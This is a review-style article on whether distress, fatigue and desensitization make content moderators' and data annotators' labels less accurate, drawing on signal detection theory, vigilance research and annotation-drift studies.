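# Distress and fatigue as sources of error when labeling harmful content

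## The work of labeling harmful content and the kinds of error it produces

Labeling harmful content means judging whether a piece of text, an image, a video or a request to an AI system breaks a written policy, and recording the verdict. Social media platforms use these verdicts to decide whether to remove posts. AI developers use them to train safety classifiers, which predict whether an item breaks a policy, and language models, which must learn which requests to decline. Labelers spend much of their working day reviewing depictions of abuse, killing and hatred, and many report trauma symptoms, exhaustion or numbness.

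Researchers have studied moderators' distress and fatigue much more than whether these make their labels less accurate. In NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, a team that interviewed moderators in India asked whether working conditions affect moderating decisions, and answered that there was not much data so far.

### Who does the labeling

Commercial content moderators are the best-documented labelers. They review users' posts, often for outsourcing firms hired by platforms. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger et al., 2021), a literature review, repeats an estimate of about 100,000 moderators worldwide. That number is uncertain, and a similar figure from an industry association, cited in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), also includes policy and engineering staff.

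Dataset annotators sort material according to guidelines so that a developer can train a model on it. For example, Kenyan workers at the outsourcing firm Sama labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence that OpenAI sent them for safety screening in ChatGPT, according to *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Raters of model outputs read a language model's answers and mark whether an answer is acceptable or which of two is better. Developers turn these judgments into refusal training data, the examples and preferences from which a model learns what to decline. Red teamers write hostile prompts themselves to see what the model will produce.

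One person often does several of these jobs. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers, 25 of whom combined at least two of moderation, data labeling and red teaming. The team recruited through companies and referrals, so this share is not an estimate for the industry. Still, the overlap makes it a little safer to apply findings about moderators to annotators, which is necessary because Zhang and colleagues found little empirical work on jobs other than moderation.

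Platforms are handing much of the reviewing to software. By June 2026, AI did half of Meta's content review and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to an Axios report that Hutchinson (2026) summarized in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. In November, Elton (2026) reported a similar shift at TikTok in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. Human labels still matter because companies train the new systems on the decisions of the people those systems will replace, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024). The items left for people are often the most complex and distressing, according to *Inside content moderation* (2025) by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

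### What a decision looks like

Before a moderator sees anything, the platform writes detailed guidelines for applying its policy, trains its staff and classifiers, and checks uploads against a database, roughly as Ofcom, the British communications regulator, outlines the process. Items that the software flags or users report go into a queue. The moderator opens an item, decides what action it needs, and the next one loads. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, mentions other data workers who receive whole projects instead of a queue.

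The pace of moderation depends on the material. Blackwell describes moderators reviewing hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, under complex policies that change often. According to the publisher's summary of Sarah Roberts's *Behind the Screen*, the number is sometimes in the thousands. One TikTok moderator interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues gave a far lower figure of about 20 reported videos an hour. He said that when the queue was empty he kept refreshing it, because his managers tracked his "utilization rate", the share of time he was using the system.

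The most specific figures come from a study in India, *To let content be or not be*, for which Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators. *Judgement call* (2025), the University of Queensland's summary of the study, reports a usual load of about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. Chatterjee estimates that this leaves 15 to 20 seconds for each item, and a moderator who never took a break would have about 19. The team reports an accuracy target of 95%, so a moderator who only just met it would disagree with the auditor on about 75 items a shift if every item were audited.

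Moderators work long hours and spend much of that time on distressing material. Abdelkadir and colleagues describe moderators who work eight to ten hours a day and may not skip an item, however graphic. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) found that 19 moderators in the United States worked about 38 hours a week on average, with 4.7 hours a day, more than half of an ordinary working day, spent sorting potentially distressing images. This group was well off by the standards of the trade, with 58% earning the equivalent of $90,000 a year or more.

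The workload itself also causes errors. Chatterjee watched over screen sharing as moderators picked items they could assess quickly and left the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and de-ranking it (making it less visible) took four, and moderators there were more likely to remove posts. A 28-year-old audio moderator said they would never recommend de-ranking because it would take time. Sixteen interviews are enough to establish that moderators take this shortcut, but hardly enough to estimate how many labels it changes. A labeler who is rested, calm and sure of the policy may still record the wrong action to save two steps, so a study that attributes errors to workers' mental states has to rule this out first.

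### What "accuracy" means

Accuracy in this work usually means agreement with someone else's judgment. Spence, DeMarco and Martellozzo, in *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, describe the target as agreeing with a manager or another quality assessor 95% of the time, and add that even trained experts find it hard to say what counts as indecent. The assessor's decision is the reference label, the answer that scorers treat as correct. A reference label can also come from a panel of experts or from the majority vote of several labelers. To test accuracy without re-reviewing everything, managers use gold items, which already have reference labels, and mix them unannounced into ordinary work. Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the reference labels, so a correct label counts as noise when the reference label is wrong.

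Figures from the European Union show how much a measured error rate depends on the reference used. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Outside dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Both figures can be right because they cover different cases. Users take only the decisions they resent to a dispute body, and those cases come from several platforms. TikTok's percentage leaves out every violation that its systems failed to act on.

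Public reports contain less information about human moderators' errors than about software's. Kieran Maynard, who describes the tables in the EU reports, writes that the table on automated means lists accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the share of violations that the system flags). The table on human resources lists the number of moderators and the languages they cover. In November 2026, Meta stated that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. The statement, which Dupré (2026) quotes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, gives no error rate for either and no reference standard. Meta employees say in the same article that the systems struggle with nuance and remove posts they should have left up.

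Reference labels are least reliable for hate speech. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) distinguish objective tasks, such as telling a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, from subjective tasks, where readers have to infer the meaning. Some inferences depend on noticing a pattern, such as a sign of sarcasm that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Others depend on what the reader already believes, so two careful people can disagree. The research that Sang and Stanton review links perceptions of hate speech to gender, ethnicity, empathy and how much a person values free speech. In one study, people with more anti-Black prejudice were more likely to treat hate speech against Black targets as protected expression.

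Platforms pay labelers to apply a policy, whatever the labelers' own views, and for many items the policy settles the label. A labeler who ignores a rule against direct attacks on people for their race or religion, for example, has made a mistake. But a policy doesn't settle every case. In another study that Sang and Stanton cite, labelers who read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions partway toward it, and agreement among them was still very low.

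Researchers measure such agreement with statistics that discount lucky matches. The best known is kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "harmful". Two people who each flag a random tenth of the items will agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), and their κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same kind of correction to larger groups of labelers. The study that used Twitter's definition had an alpha of 0.29. Sang and Stanton also cite a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for comments that two expert moderators had annotated. That kappa would mean the moderators agreed on 73% of the comments if each had flagged half of them, or about 90% if each had flagged a tenth, and both figures are below the 95% that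 employers ask for.

A labeler may find posts that attack her own group more upsetting than her colleagues do, and may also, with good reason, mark them as hateful more often. Scoring her against the majority vote would then make it look as if distress had caused an error. It is safer to test labelers on items to which the policy gives a clear answer, or to compare a labeler with her own earlier work. Drift, a change over time in one labeler's accuracy, threshold or behavior, is easier to interpret than a difference between two labelers, which may only reflect their different perspectives.

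### Distress, fatigue and desensitization

Distress covers negative emotional reactions and symptoms caused by the material or the job, from brief upset at one video to post-traumatic stress disorder. Spence and colleagues distinguish secondary traumatic stress, whose symptoms resemble those of post-traumatic stress and include intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, from burnout, which consists of emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. They describe compassion fatigue as exhaustion from the chronic use of empathy, and researchers often treat it as a combination of burnout and secondary traumatic stress.

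Fatigue, in the sense that matters for labels, is a reduced capacity or willingness to pay attention after sustained work, whatever the content. It can occur without distress, as when someone spends nine hours sorting photographs of receipts. A moderator can also become distressed within minutes of starting work, before any fatigue sets in. Compassion fatigue therefore belongs mostly with distress, despite its name, and burnout doesn't fit neatly into either category.

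Desensitization is a weaker emotional reaction to material after repeated exposure to it. "Seeing all these things becomes normal to you", a former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues. If a questionnaire asks how upset a person feels right after viewing an item, desensitization would lower the rating and distress would raise it, but one person may have both. Some moderators in the same interviews spoke of disconnecting from themselves at work, or of finding a road crash funny and unreal as a way of coping, while others described fear and flashbacks long after they had left the job. A labeler's calm at work is therefore poor evidence that they are well. It is also poor evidence about the accuracy of their labels, because a person may feel nothing while watching a video of a killing and still know which rule it breaks.

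Distress, fatigue and desensitization may each produce a different kind of mistake. Steiger and colleagues quote a passage describing how careful video review can involve pausing, rewinding and zooming in to see what is happening, so a distressed labeler who looks away to protect herself misses part of the evidence. A fatigued labeler may stop reading properly and just pick a label. A desensitized one might need to see more gore before flagging an item. These mechanisms are guesses, and a single accuracy percentage can't distinguish between them.

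### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Comparing a labeler's verdicts with the reference labels gives four possible results, and a table of their counts is called a confusion matrix. A harmful item is a hit (a true positive) if the labeler flags it and a miss (a false negative) if she lets it through. An acceptable item is a false alarm (a false positive) if she flags it and a correct approval (a true negative) if she approves it. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) treats each false positive as a violation of someone's freedom of expression and each false negative as a failure to act against discriminatory content.

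Accuracy is the number of hits and correct approvals divided by the number of items. Wei and colleagues object to it for two reasons that apply to people as much as to software. First, it misleads when one class is much larger than the other. Facebook has reported that roughly 2 in 1,000 posts contain hate speech, and at that rate a labeler who approved everything unseen would be 99.8% accurate. Second, accuracy does not show whether a platform is removing too much or too little.

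Two rates describe a labeler's errors better. The hit rate H, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that she flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable items that she flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, uses H and F to measure how well the labeler tells harmful items from acceptable ones and how readily she says "harmful".

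The model assumes that every item gives the labeler some impression of how harmful it is. These impressions follow a bell curve for acceptable items and another, with the same spread but a higher average, for harmful items. The labeler flags any item whose impression falls above a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that an item must seem more harmful than the midpoint before the labeler flags it.

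d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

A hypothetical labeler reviews 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. This is about two thirds of a shift at the Indian moderators' pace. At the start she has H = 0.90 and F = 0.05, so d′ = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93 and c = 0.18. Then either her threshold rises, making her more reluctant to call anything harmful, or she begins to have lapses, in which she labels items without proper attention.

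| | Start | Threshold shift | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Hits | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Misses | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 45 | 18 | 90 |
| Correct approvals | 855 | 882 | 810 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.12 |
| Threshold c | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 96.2% | 89.0% |
| κ with reference labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

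After the threshold shift, the labeler misses twice as many harmful items as before, but her accuracy rises from below a 95% target to above it. Her kappa also rises, so correcting for chance agreement does not reveal the problem. Accuracy rises because there are nine acceptable items for every harmful one, and the 27 false alarms she now avoids outnumber the 10 extra misses. If half of the items in the queue were harmful, the same shift would lower her accuracy from 92.5% to 89%. It lowers accuracy whenever more than about 23% of the items are harmful. Only d′ and c give the same account of the change in both queues. Her d′ is nearly unchanged, meaning she can tell harmful from acceptable items about as well as before, and the change in c shows that she has moved her cutoff.

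The lapses column also has 20 misses, and it has twice as many false alarms as the start. These numbers could arise if the labeler stopped attending to about 18% of the items, flagged a third of those at random, and judged the rest exactly as before. Her d′ drops, which a change of threshold alone cannot cause in this model. Her accuracy is now 89%, below the 90% she would get by approving all 1,000 items without opening them.

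Real lapses need not be random, though, and the measures are then harder to interpret than the table suggests. Suppose she clicks "approve" whenever she stops attending. If this happens on one item in nine, H falls to 0.80 and F to about 0.044. Accuracy is then 94.0%, d′ about 2.54 and c about 0.43. This looks like a mild loss of sensitivity and a higher threshold, although her judgment of the items she does look at hasn't changed. On a platform where removal is the quickest way to the next item, inattention would raise F instead. A lower d′ can also come from a batch in a language she reads badly or from a recent policy change.

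## How fatigue changes labels over a session and over weeks

Fatigue within a session builds up over minutes or hours and should ease after a break. Changes over weeks are harder to interpret, because by then a labeler has also gained practice, forgotten parts of the guidelines and perhaps moved on to different material. Psychologists have measured changes within a session since the 1940s, mostly with simple displays that resemble a radar screen. The evidence on changes over weeks comes from crowd workers and small annotation projects, and very few of the people involved were labeling harmful content.

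### The vigilance decrement

People who watch for occasional targets detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began to study it during the Second World War, when he saw radar operators become less accurate over long periods of monitoring, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. In their review *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth's observers reliably got worse after the first half hour, whether they were watching or listening. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be more attentive had no effect.

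An observer may detect fewer targets because her sensitivity (d′) has fallen or because her threshold (c) has risen. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that the detection rate alone can't separate these causes, and that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to estimate d′ or c reliably.

Researchers have argued about the two causes since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a higher threshold and Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note that detections did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, but a second experiment by Broadbent and Gregory also found no loss of sensitivity. In the 1970s Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed more than ten studies that agreed with Broadbent and Gregory. The reports of lower sensitivity that he listed came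 mostly from Mackworth and Taylor, who kept using the same task, in which observers watch for a brief pause in a moving clock hand. A 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, also found changes in bias, lapses and guesses but not in sensitivity.

Lapses in attention complicate all of these measurements. Klein and Feltmate explain that when an observer looks away, daydreams or falls asleep, the results are hard to distinguish from a raised threshold combined with a loss of sensitivity. A labeler who clicked "approve" whenever she stopped paying attention would produce similar results.

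Unlike someone watching a radar screen, a labeler usually gets the next item only after dealing with the last one, so when she is tired she can slow down instead of missing something, unless a quota prevents it. She also has to label every item, so a lapse produces whichever label is easiest to give. The moderators in India spend 15 to 20 seconds per item, which is between the paces of the two 1963 experiments. Responses came about every five seconds in Mackworth and Taylor's experiment and at most once a minute in Broadbent and Gregory's. Some early researchers thought that slow tasks raise the threshold and fast ones lower sensitivity, but others have recently challenged the claim about sensitivity. The best guess for a long moderation shift is therefore a rising threshold with occasional lapses. In a mostly harmless queue, this change could be hard to see in the moderator's overall accuracy.

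### Depleted attention and falling motivation

Psychologists also disagree about why the decrement happens. On the resource-depletion account, monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which a person can't restore while the task continues. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes this as the predominant explanation. It predicts that harder tasks should wear people out faster. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that experiments have confirmed this prediction and that lack of sleep seems to make the decrement worse.

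Other accounts assume the attention is still there but goes elsewhere. In the resource-control account, people gradually lose control over their attention, and more of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. In the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the task against other uses of their minds and may decide it's no longer worth the effort. According to *A review of visual sustained attention*, motivation falls as the task goes on in both models.

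Lupiáñez and colleagues describe recent experiments by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues that support the role of motivation. Raising people's motivation and interest slowed the growth of mind wandering and media multitasking and lessened the decline in performance. A telephone call seems too short to restore depleted mental resources, so Mackworth's result fits falling motivation or control better. But urging his observers to pay attention did not help, which suggests that motivation is not the whole explanation. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the decrement.

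An employer who accepts the depletion account would shorten sessions, while one who accepts the motivational accounts might try feedback or more varied work. A drop in accuracy during a shift fits either account, so the employer can't use it to choose between these remedies.

### How one label affects the next

A labeler's answers can also change during a session because of the order of the items, without any fatigue. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a label depends on the one before it, using this model:

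current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × reference label + random error

If a labeler judges each item only on its merits, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means that labels are biased toward the previous answer, and a negative one means that they are biased away from it. Because the model includes a reference label, a nonzero β₁ is evidence of mistakes and not just of similar items appearing together.

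In two yes-or-no tasks with expert reference labels, the team found that workers were less likely to choose an answer if they had just chosen it. In one task, workers judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.567, so the odds of choosing an answer were about 43% lower right after choosing it. Perhaps these workers expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect black after a run of red at roulette. Each task had only 10 or 20 items, too few to tire anyone.

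Mathur and colleagues found the opposite in ratings of machine translations, where the bias shrank during the task. Each task had 100 sentences, and scores drifted slightly toward the previous score. For reliable workers, β₁, which measures this drift, was 0.044 in the first third of the task, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. If fatigue caused the bias, it should have grown. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were still getting used to the scale at the start. Workers whose scores had failed the quality checks had a much larger β₁ throughout, between 0.17 and 0.23. The study used the average score of at least 15 good workers as its reference, which is a weaker standard than expert labels.

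Asking more people does not remove the bias if they all see the items in the same order. In the translation task, a sentence that followed a high-scoring one received a score 0.18 standard deviations above a sentence that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order, so that the errors partly cancel out.

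The order in which annotators see texts can also change how they judge tone. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but a moderator could be affected in the same way, and a milder video may seem acceptable after ten violent ones. The paper cites Beck and colleagues (2024) for similar order effects in labels of hate speech and offensive language.

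It's hard to say which of two such labels is wrong. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an experiment on hate speech, collected new labels for old tweets under five versions of the same task. In one version, annotators judged all their tweets for hate speech, then judged them again for offensive language. The paper does not treat the tweets' original labels as more correct than the new ones, so its order effects show that labels are unstable, but not that they become less accurate. Each annotator labeled at most 50 tweets. At 20 seconds per judgment, a single pass would take about 17 minutes, well short of the half hour after which the performance of Mackworth's observers declined.

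### Eight batches of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of labels changing over weeks. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana. All were native speakers studying African languages. They practiced on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labeled the rest in seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label.

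The students labeled ordinary tweets, including political and social commentary, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The team had not selected the tweets for harmful content, so the study provides no evidence about distress. It also measured only agreement among the three students and had no reference labels for checking their accuracy.

Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement among the students with Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance. It fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. If the calculation counted all five labels, the share of pairs of students who agreed on a tweet fell from about 94% to 68%. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent and on its own would have hidden the decline.

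Most disagreements were between negative and neutral (1,448 cases, against 420 between positive and neutral). Setswana commentary often uses irony and indirect phrasing, so this boundary is unclear even to an attentive reader. Abdulmumin and colleagues report that negative–neutral confusion grew in later batches, but elsewhere in the paper they call it stable and attribute the decline to disagreements of every kind. They compared 1,565 early tweets with 2,000 late ones, so the raw counts should grow somewhat even if the rate of confusion did not.

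The students also gave the same label in longer unbroken runs as the work went on. Mean run length rose from 1.4 or 1.5 identical labels in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh. The rise was consistent for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly from the fifth batch on and for the same two students. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign of "autopilot", in which a labeler repeats an answer without deliberating.

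But run length also depends on the mix of labels. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each label, a labeler who judges randomly ordered items carefully will have a mean run length of roughly

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

About 15% of the tweets in the finished dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the average run of identical labels would be about 1.6 tweets if they came in random order. A student who carefully labeled a randomly ordered batch that was 60% neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive would average 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't adjust for the label mix of each batch, so a larger share of neutral tweets in the later batches might explain part of the rise in run length.

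The students worked faster as the project went on. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 by the sixth batch. Yet speed did not predict agreement. The largest gain in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after speed had leveled off. Tweets on which all three students agreed took about as long as tweets on which they all differed. This makes rushing a less likely cause of the decline, but it could still have contributed, since an easy tweet and a carelessly skimmed one may both take five seconds. Detecting inattention from times alone requires a model of how long each item should take.

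### Whether fatigue explains the decline

What did predict agreement was how close together in time the students had labeled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Approximate agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

The last column again assumes five labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at nearly the same time have similar energy levels and are likely to read borderline cases the same way. They attribute the later decline and the longer runs to reduced engagement.

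This explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Energy and interpretation shouldn't change much between one minute and half an hour, but kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 over that interval and then stays level for a day. It is also surprising that three people agreed on 98% of judgments when many of those judgments concern a boundary that the paper calls genuinely ambiguous.

The students may have consulted each other. They were supposed to work independently, without access to each other's labels, and the paper reports no sign that anyone broke this rule. However, three people can only label 901 tweets within a minute of each other if they start at about the same time and keep the same pace, which would be easy if they were sitting in one room. A remark about a difficult tweet would then be enough to raise agreement, and timestamps can't show whether anyone spoke. If the students did consult,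 the starting kappa of 0.92 was too high, and part of the decline is a return to the level of agreement that three independent readers would reach.

On average, the students' labels for the same tweet were less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh, so comparing close and distant labels largely means comparing early and late batches. Comparing them within a single batch would help separate the effect of the time between labels from that of the project's stage, and the team has published the timestamps needed to do this.

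Exams are another possible explanation for the drop in agreement. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks in March. The fifth, where agreement dropped most, coincided with the end of a quarter, when assignments and tests pile up. The seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues use this calendar to explain why the students spread their work over more days. But students with deadlines may also be short of sleep and impatient to finish, so their labels could get worse for reasons unrelated to the labeling itself.

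Fatigue from the labeling itself is unlikely to be the main cause. Labeling 3,565 tweets at 9 to 20 seconds each takes between 9 and 20 hours, and the students had about ten weeks. A moderator in India reviews that many items in less than two and a half shifts. The students could have been tired by the end of a sitting, but the batch figures don't separate the start of a sitting from its end.

With three people, one student's bad month affects two of the three pairs. Abdulmumin and colleagues also argue that the late tweets were no harder to label, because neither a tweet's length nor doubts about whether it was in Setswana predicted agreement. But those measures would not detect a batch with more irony. The study shows that agreement can collapse during a project while the overall figure still looks excellent. It does not establish whether fatigue was the reason, or whether the late labels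 were less accurate.

### Drift in other small projects

Labels can change between days while staying steady within each day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, two annotators judged whether examples were annoying. One of them applied this label to 5.6% of the 2026 items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. A gradual loss of attention would have changed the rate within a batch, so it seems more likely that the annotator returned to the task with a different threshold.

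The project also hid 80 repeated items among the others to see whether each annotator would give the same answer twice. The annotator whose rate had jumped changed two of them to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Repeated items measure only consistency, and an annotator can be consistently wrong, so checking accuracy over time requires enough gold items to detect a small change.

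The material being labeled can also change agreement from week to week. For *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) employed seven raters for 17 hours a week over ten weeks to label comments from news sites. In weeks with more toxic comments, agreement on qualities such as compassion and reasoning fell. Such comments showed almost none of these qualities, and the raters were straining to find examples. A manager looking only at the weekly figures might have blamed the drop on the raters' mental state. The team notes that its agreement measure does not reflect the quality of the labels.

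Most raters in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' study improved with practice, and they were still finding problems with the definitions weeks after starting. The team held weekly meetings to discuss difficult comments, and agreement was higher than in an earlier dataset labeled by isolated crowd workers. The toxic comments distressed some raters and reduced the time they were willing to work, but the study did not measure whether distressed raters' labels were wrong.

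### Stable work over months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study, provides the strongest evidence against a long-term decline. It examined about nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The team concentrated on people who had completed at least 100 tasks and expected obvious signs of fatigue.

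The workers' average accuracy hardly changed. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for image descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for the checking task. Workers got about 25% faster at checking, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, without losing accuracy. This agrees with the Setswana result that speed and quality can change independently.

The reference label was a majority vote of other workers, which is normally a weak standard, so Hata and colleagues tested it. Their own judgments matched the majority on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and a new set of workers reached the same verdict on 99.3% of 15,000 items six months later. They also ran an experiment in which 1,134 workers judged whether short descriptions matched images, with the pass mark on gold items set at either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy on the gold items was between 93% and 95% at both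 pass marks, so workers were not doing the minimum needed to get paid.

About 7% of workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions started to cut corners by repeating generic sentences that were true of almost any picture. Their accuracy was fine, so a check on correctness alone would have missed the change.

The main reason not to expect the same stability from moderators is that these workers could stop whenever they liked. In the strictest version of the experiment, where workers could see their own score, 200 of 267 stopped once it fell below the 96% pass mark, leaving those whose accuracy had held up. Hata and colleagues think workers may also have taken breaks when they felt tired. They contrast this freedom with the long mandatory shifts of US Air Force personnel, whose thinking and physical condition deteriorated as the shifts went on. Moderators who work eight to ten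 hours and may not skip an item have conditions more like those of the Air Force personnel.

Most people also did a modest amount of work. Among those who had described images for at least 100 tasks, the median worker put in about 23 hours in total, although the busiest 1% of all workers on that task worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days. The analysis followed each worker from first task to last, mixing the beginnings and ends of many sittings, so it would hide a decline that a night's sleep repaired. The images were harmless, and the gold items were obvious, such as "a very tall sailboat" attached to a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such items would catch a worker who had stopped looking, but not one whose judgment of borderline cases had shifted.

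### Breaks and session limits

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence that breaks help. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an early study in which observers got a 30-second interruption every five minutes. Without interruptions, people detected fewer targets and reacted more slowly as the watch went on, and the short pauses markedly reduced both effects. In another early study, reaction times improved after an interruption, and more so after a longer one. Feedback is an alternative to rest. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that regular feedback reduced the decline in performance by an amount that depended on cognitive ability.

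Hata and colleagues cite research in which people who chose their own breaks misjudged how much rest they needed, recovered incompletely and did worse after the break. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues found that their raters benefited from deciding how many hours they could work without feeling overwhelmed, though this finding is about how the raters coped, not how well they performed. None of these studies assigned content moderators to different break schedules and scored their labels against reference labels.

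Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, designed software that picks an annotator for each item using past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The software reduced errors, but the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%. The result shows what such software might achieve if fatigue had that effect, not how much fatigue changes real annotators' labels.

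Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. For the Setswana students, that would have meant about one to three hours of labeling, with plenty of time for rest. But labelers who work at the same time may also get tired or shift their thresholds at the same time, which would keep their agreement high while their accuracy fell. Among other things, the team also proposes relabeling a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch and reporting agreement for each batch, which would at least reveal some of the changes that don't show up in a single overall figure.

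They also suggest a rest break or a discussion when mean run length passes 1.8. That limit would not work in a moderation queue. If one item in ten is harmful and the labeler judges every item correctly, her mean run length is about 5.6. A useful alarm would have to compare her mean run length with the length expected from the mix of items, and allow for queues that group similar posts together. Even then it would show only that her pattern of answers had changed.

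## Trauma symptoms, exhaustion and the accuracy of decisions

The usual argument that distress makes labels less accurate has two steps. First, disturbing images, videos and texts cause intrusive memories, avoidance, poor sleep or emotional exhaustion. Second, these symptoms make labelers less attentive, reduce the time they spend looking at the content, or bias their decisions. Most of the evidence concerns the first step.

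### How symptoms could lead to wrong labels

An intrusive memory is an unwanted thought or image that comes to mind without warning. Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, describe moderators who had intrusive images of child sexual abuse after reviewing it, often when they saw children. Such memories should cause lapses and lower a labeler's sensitivity (d′) because they take attention away from the item being labeled.

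Rough arithmetic suggests that this effect is small for most people. The 166 international moderators who answered the survey in *I've Seen Enough* reported an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks. If all of these came during ten shifts, that is 1.3 per shift. At the pace of the moderators in India, a memory that occupied someone for a minute and a half would cover about five items, so six or seven items in a shift of 1,500, or 0.4%, would be affected. But answers varied widely, and the scale ran to 100 or more. A person with 100 memories in two weeks might have 50 affected items in a shift, or about 3%, though many of those labels would still be right.

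Avoidance could reduce accuracy more on each item. A labeler may look away from a beating or close the video early, which would mostly produce misses, or she may remove it at once to be rid of it, which would produce false alarms. Surveys of moderators instead measure "avoidant coping," which covers denial, distraction and drinking as responses to stress in general. A person can do all of these at home and still watch every video to the end.

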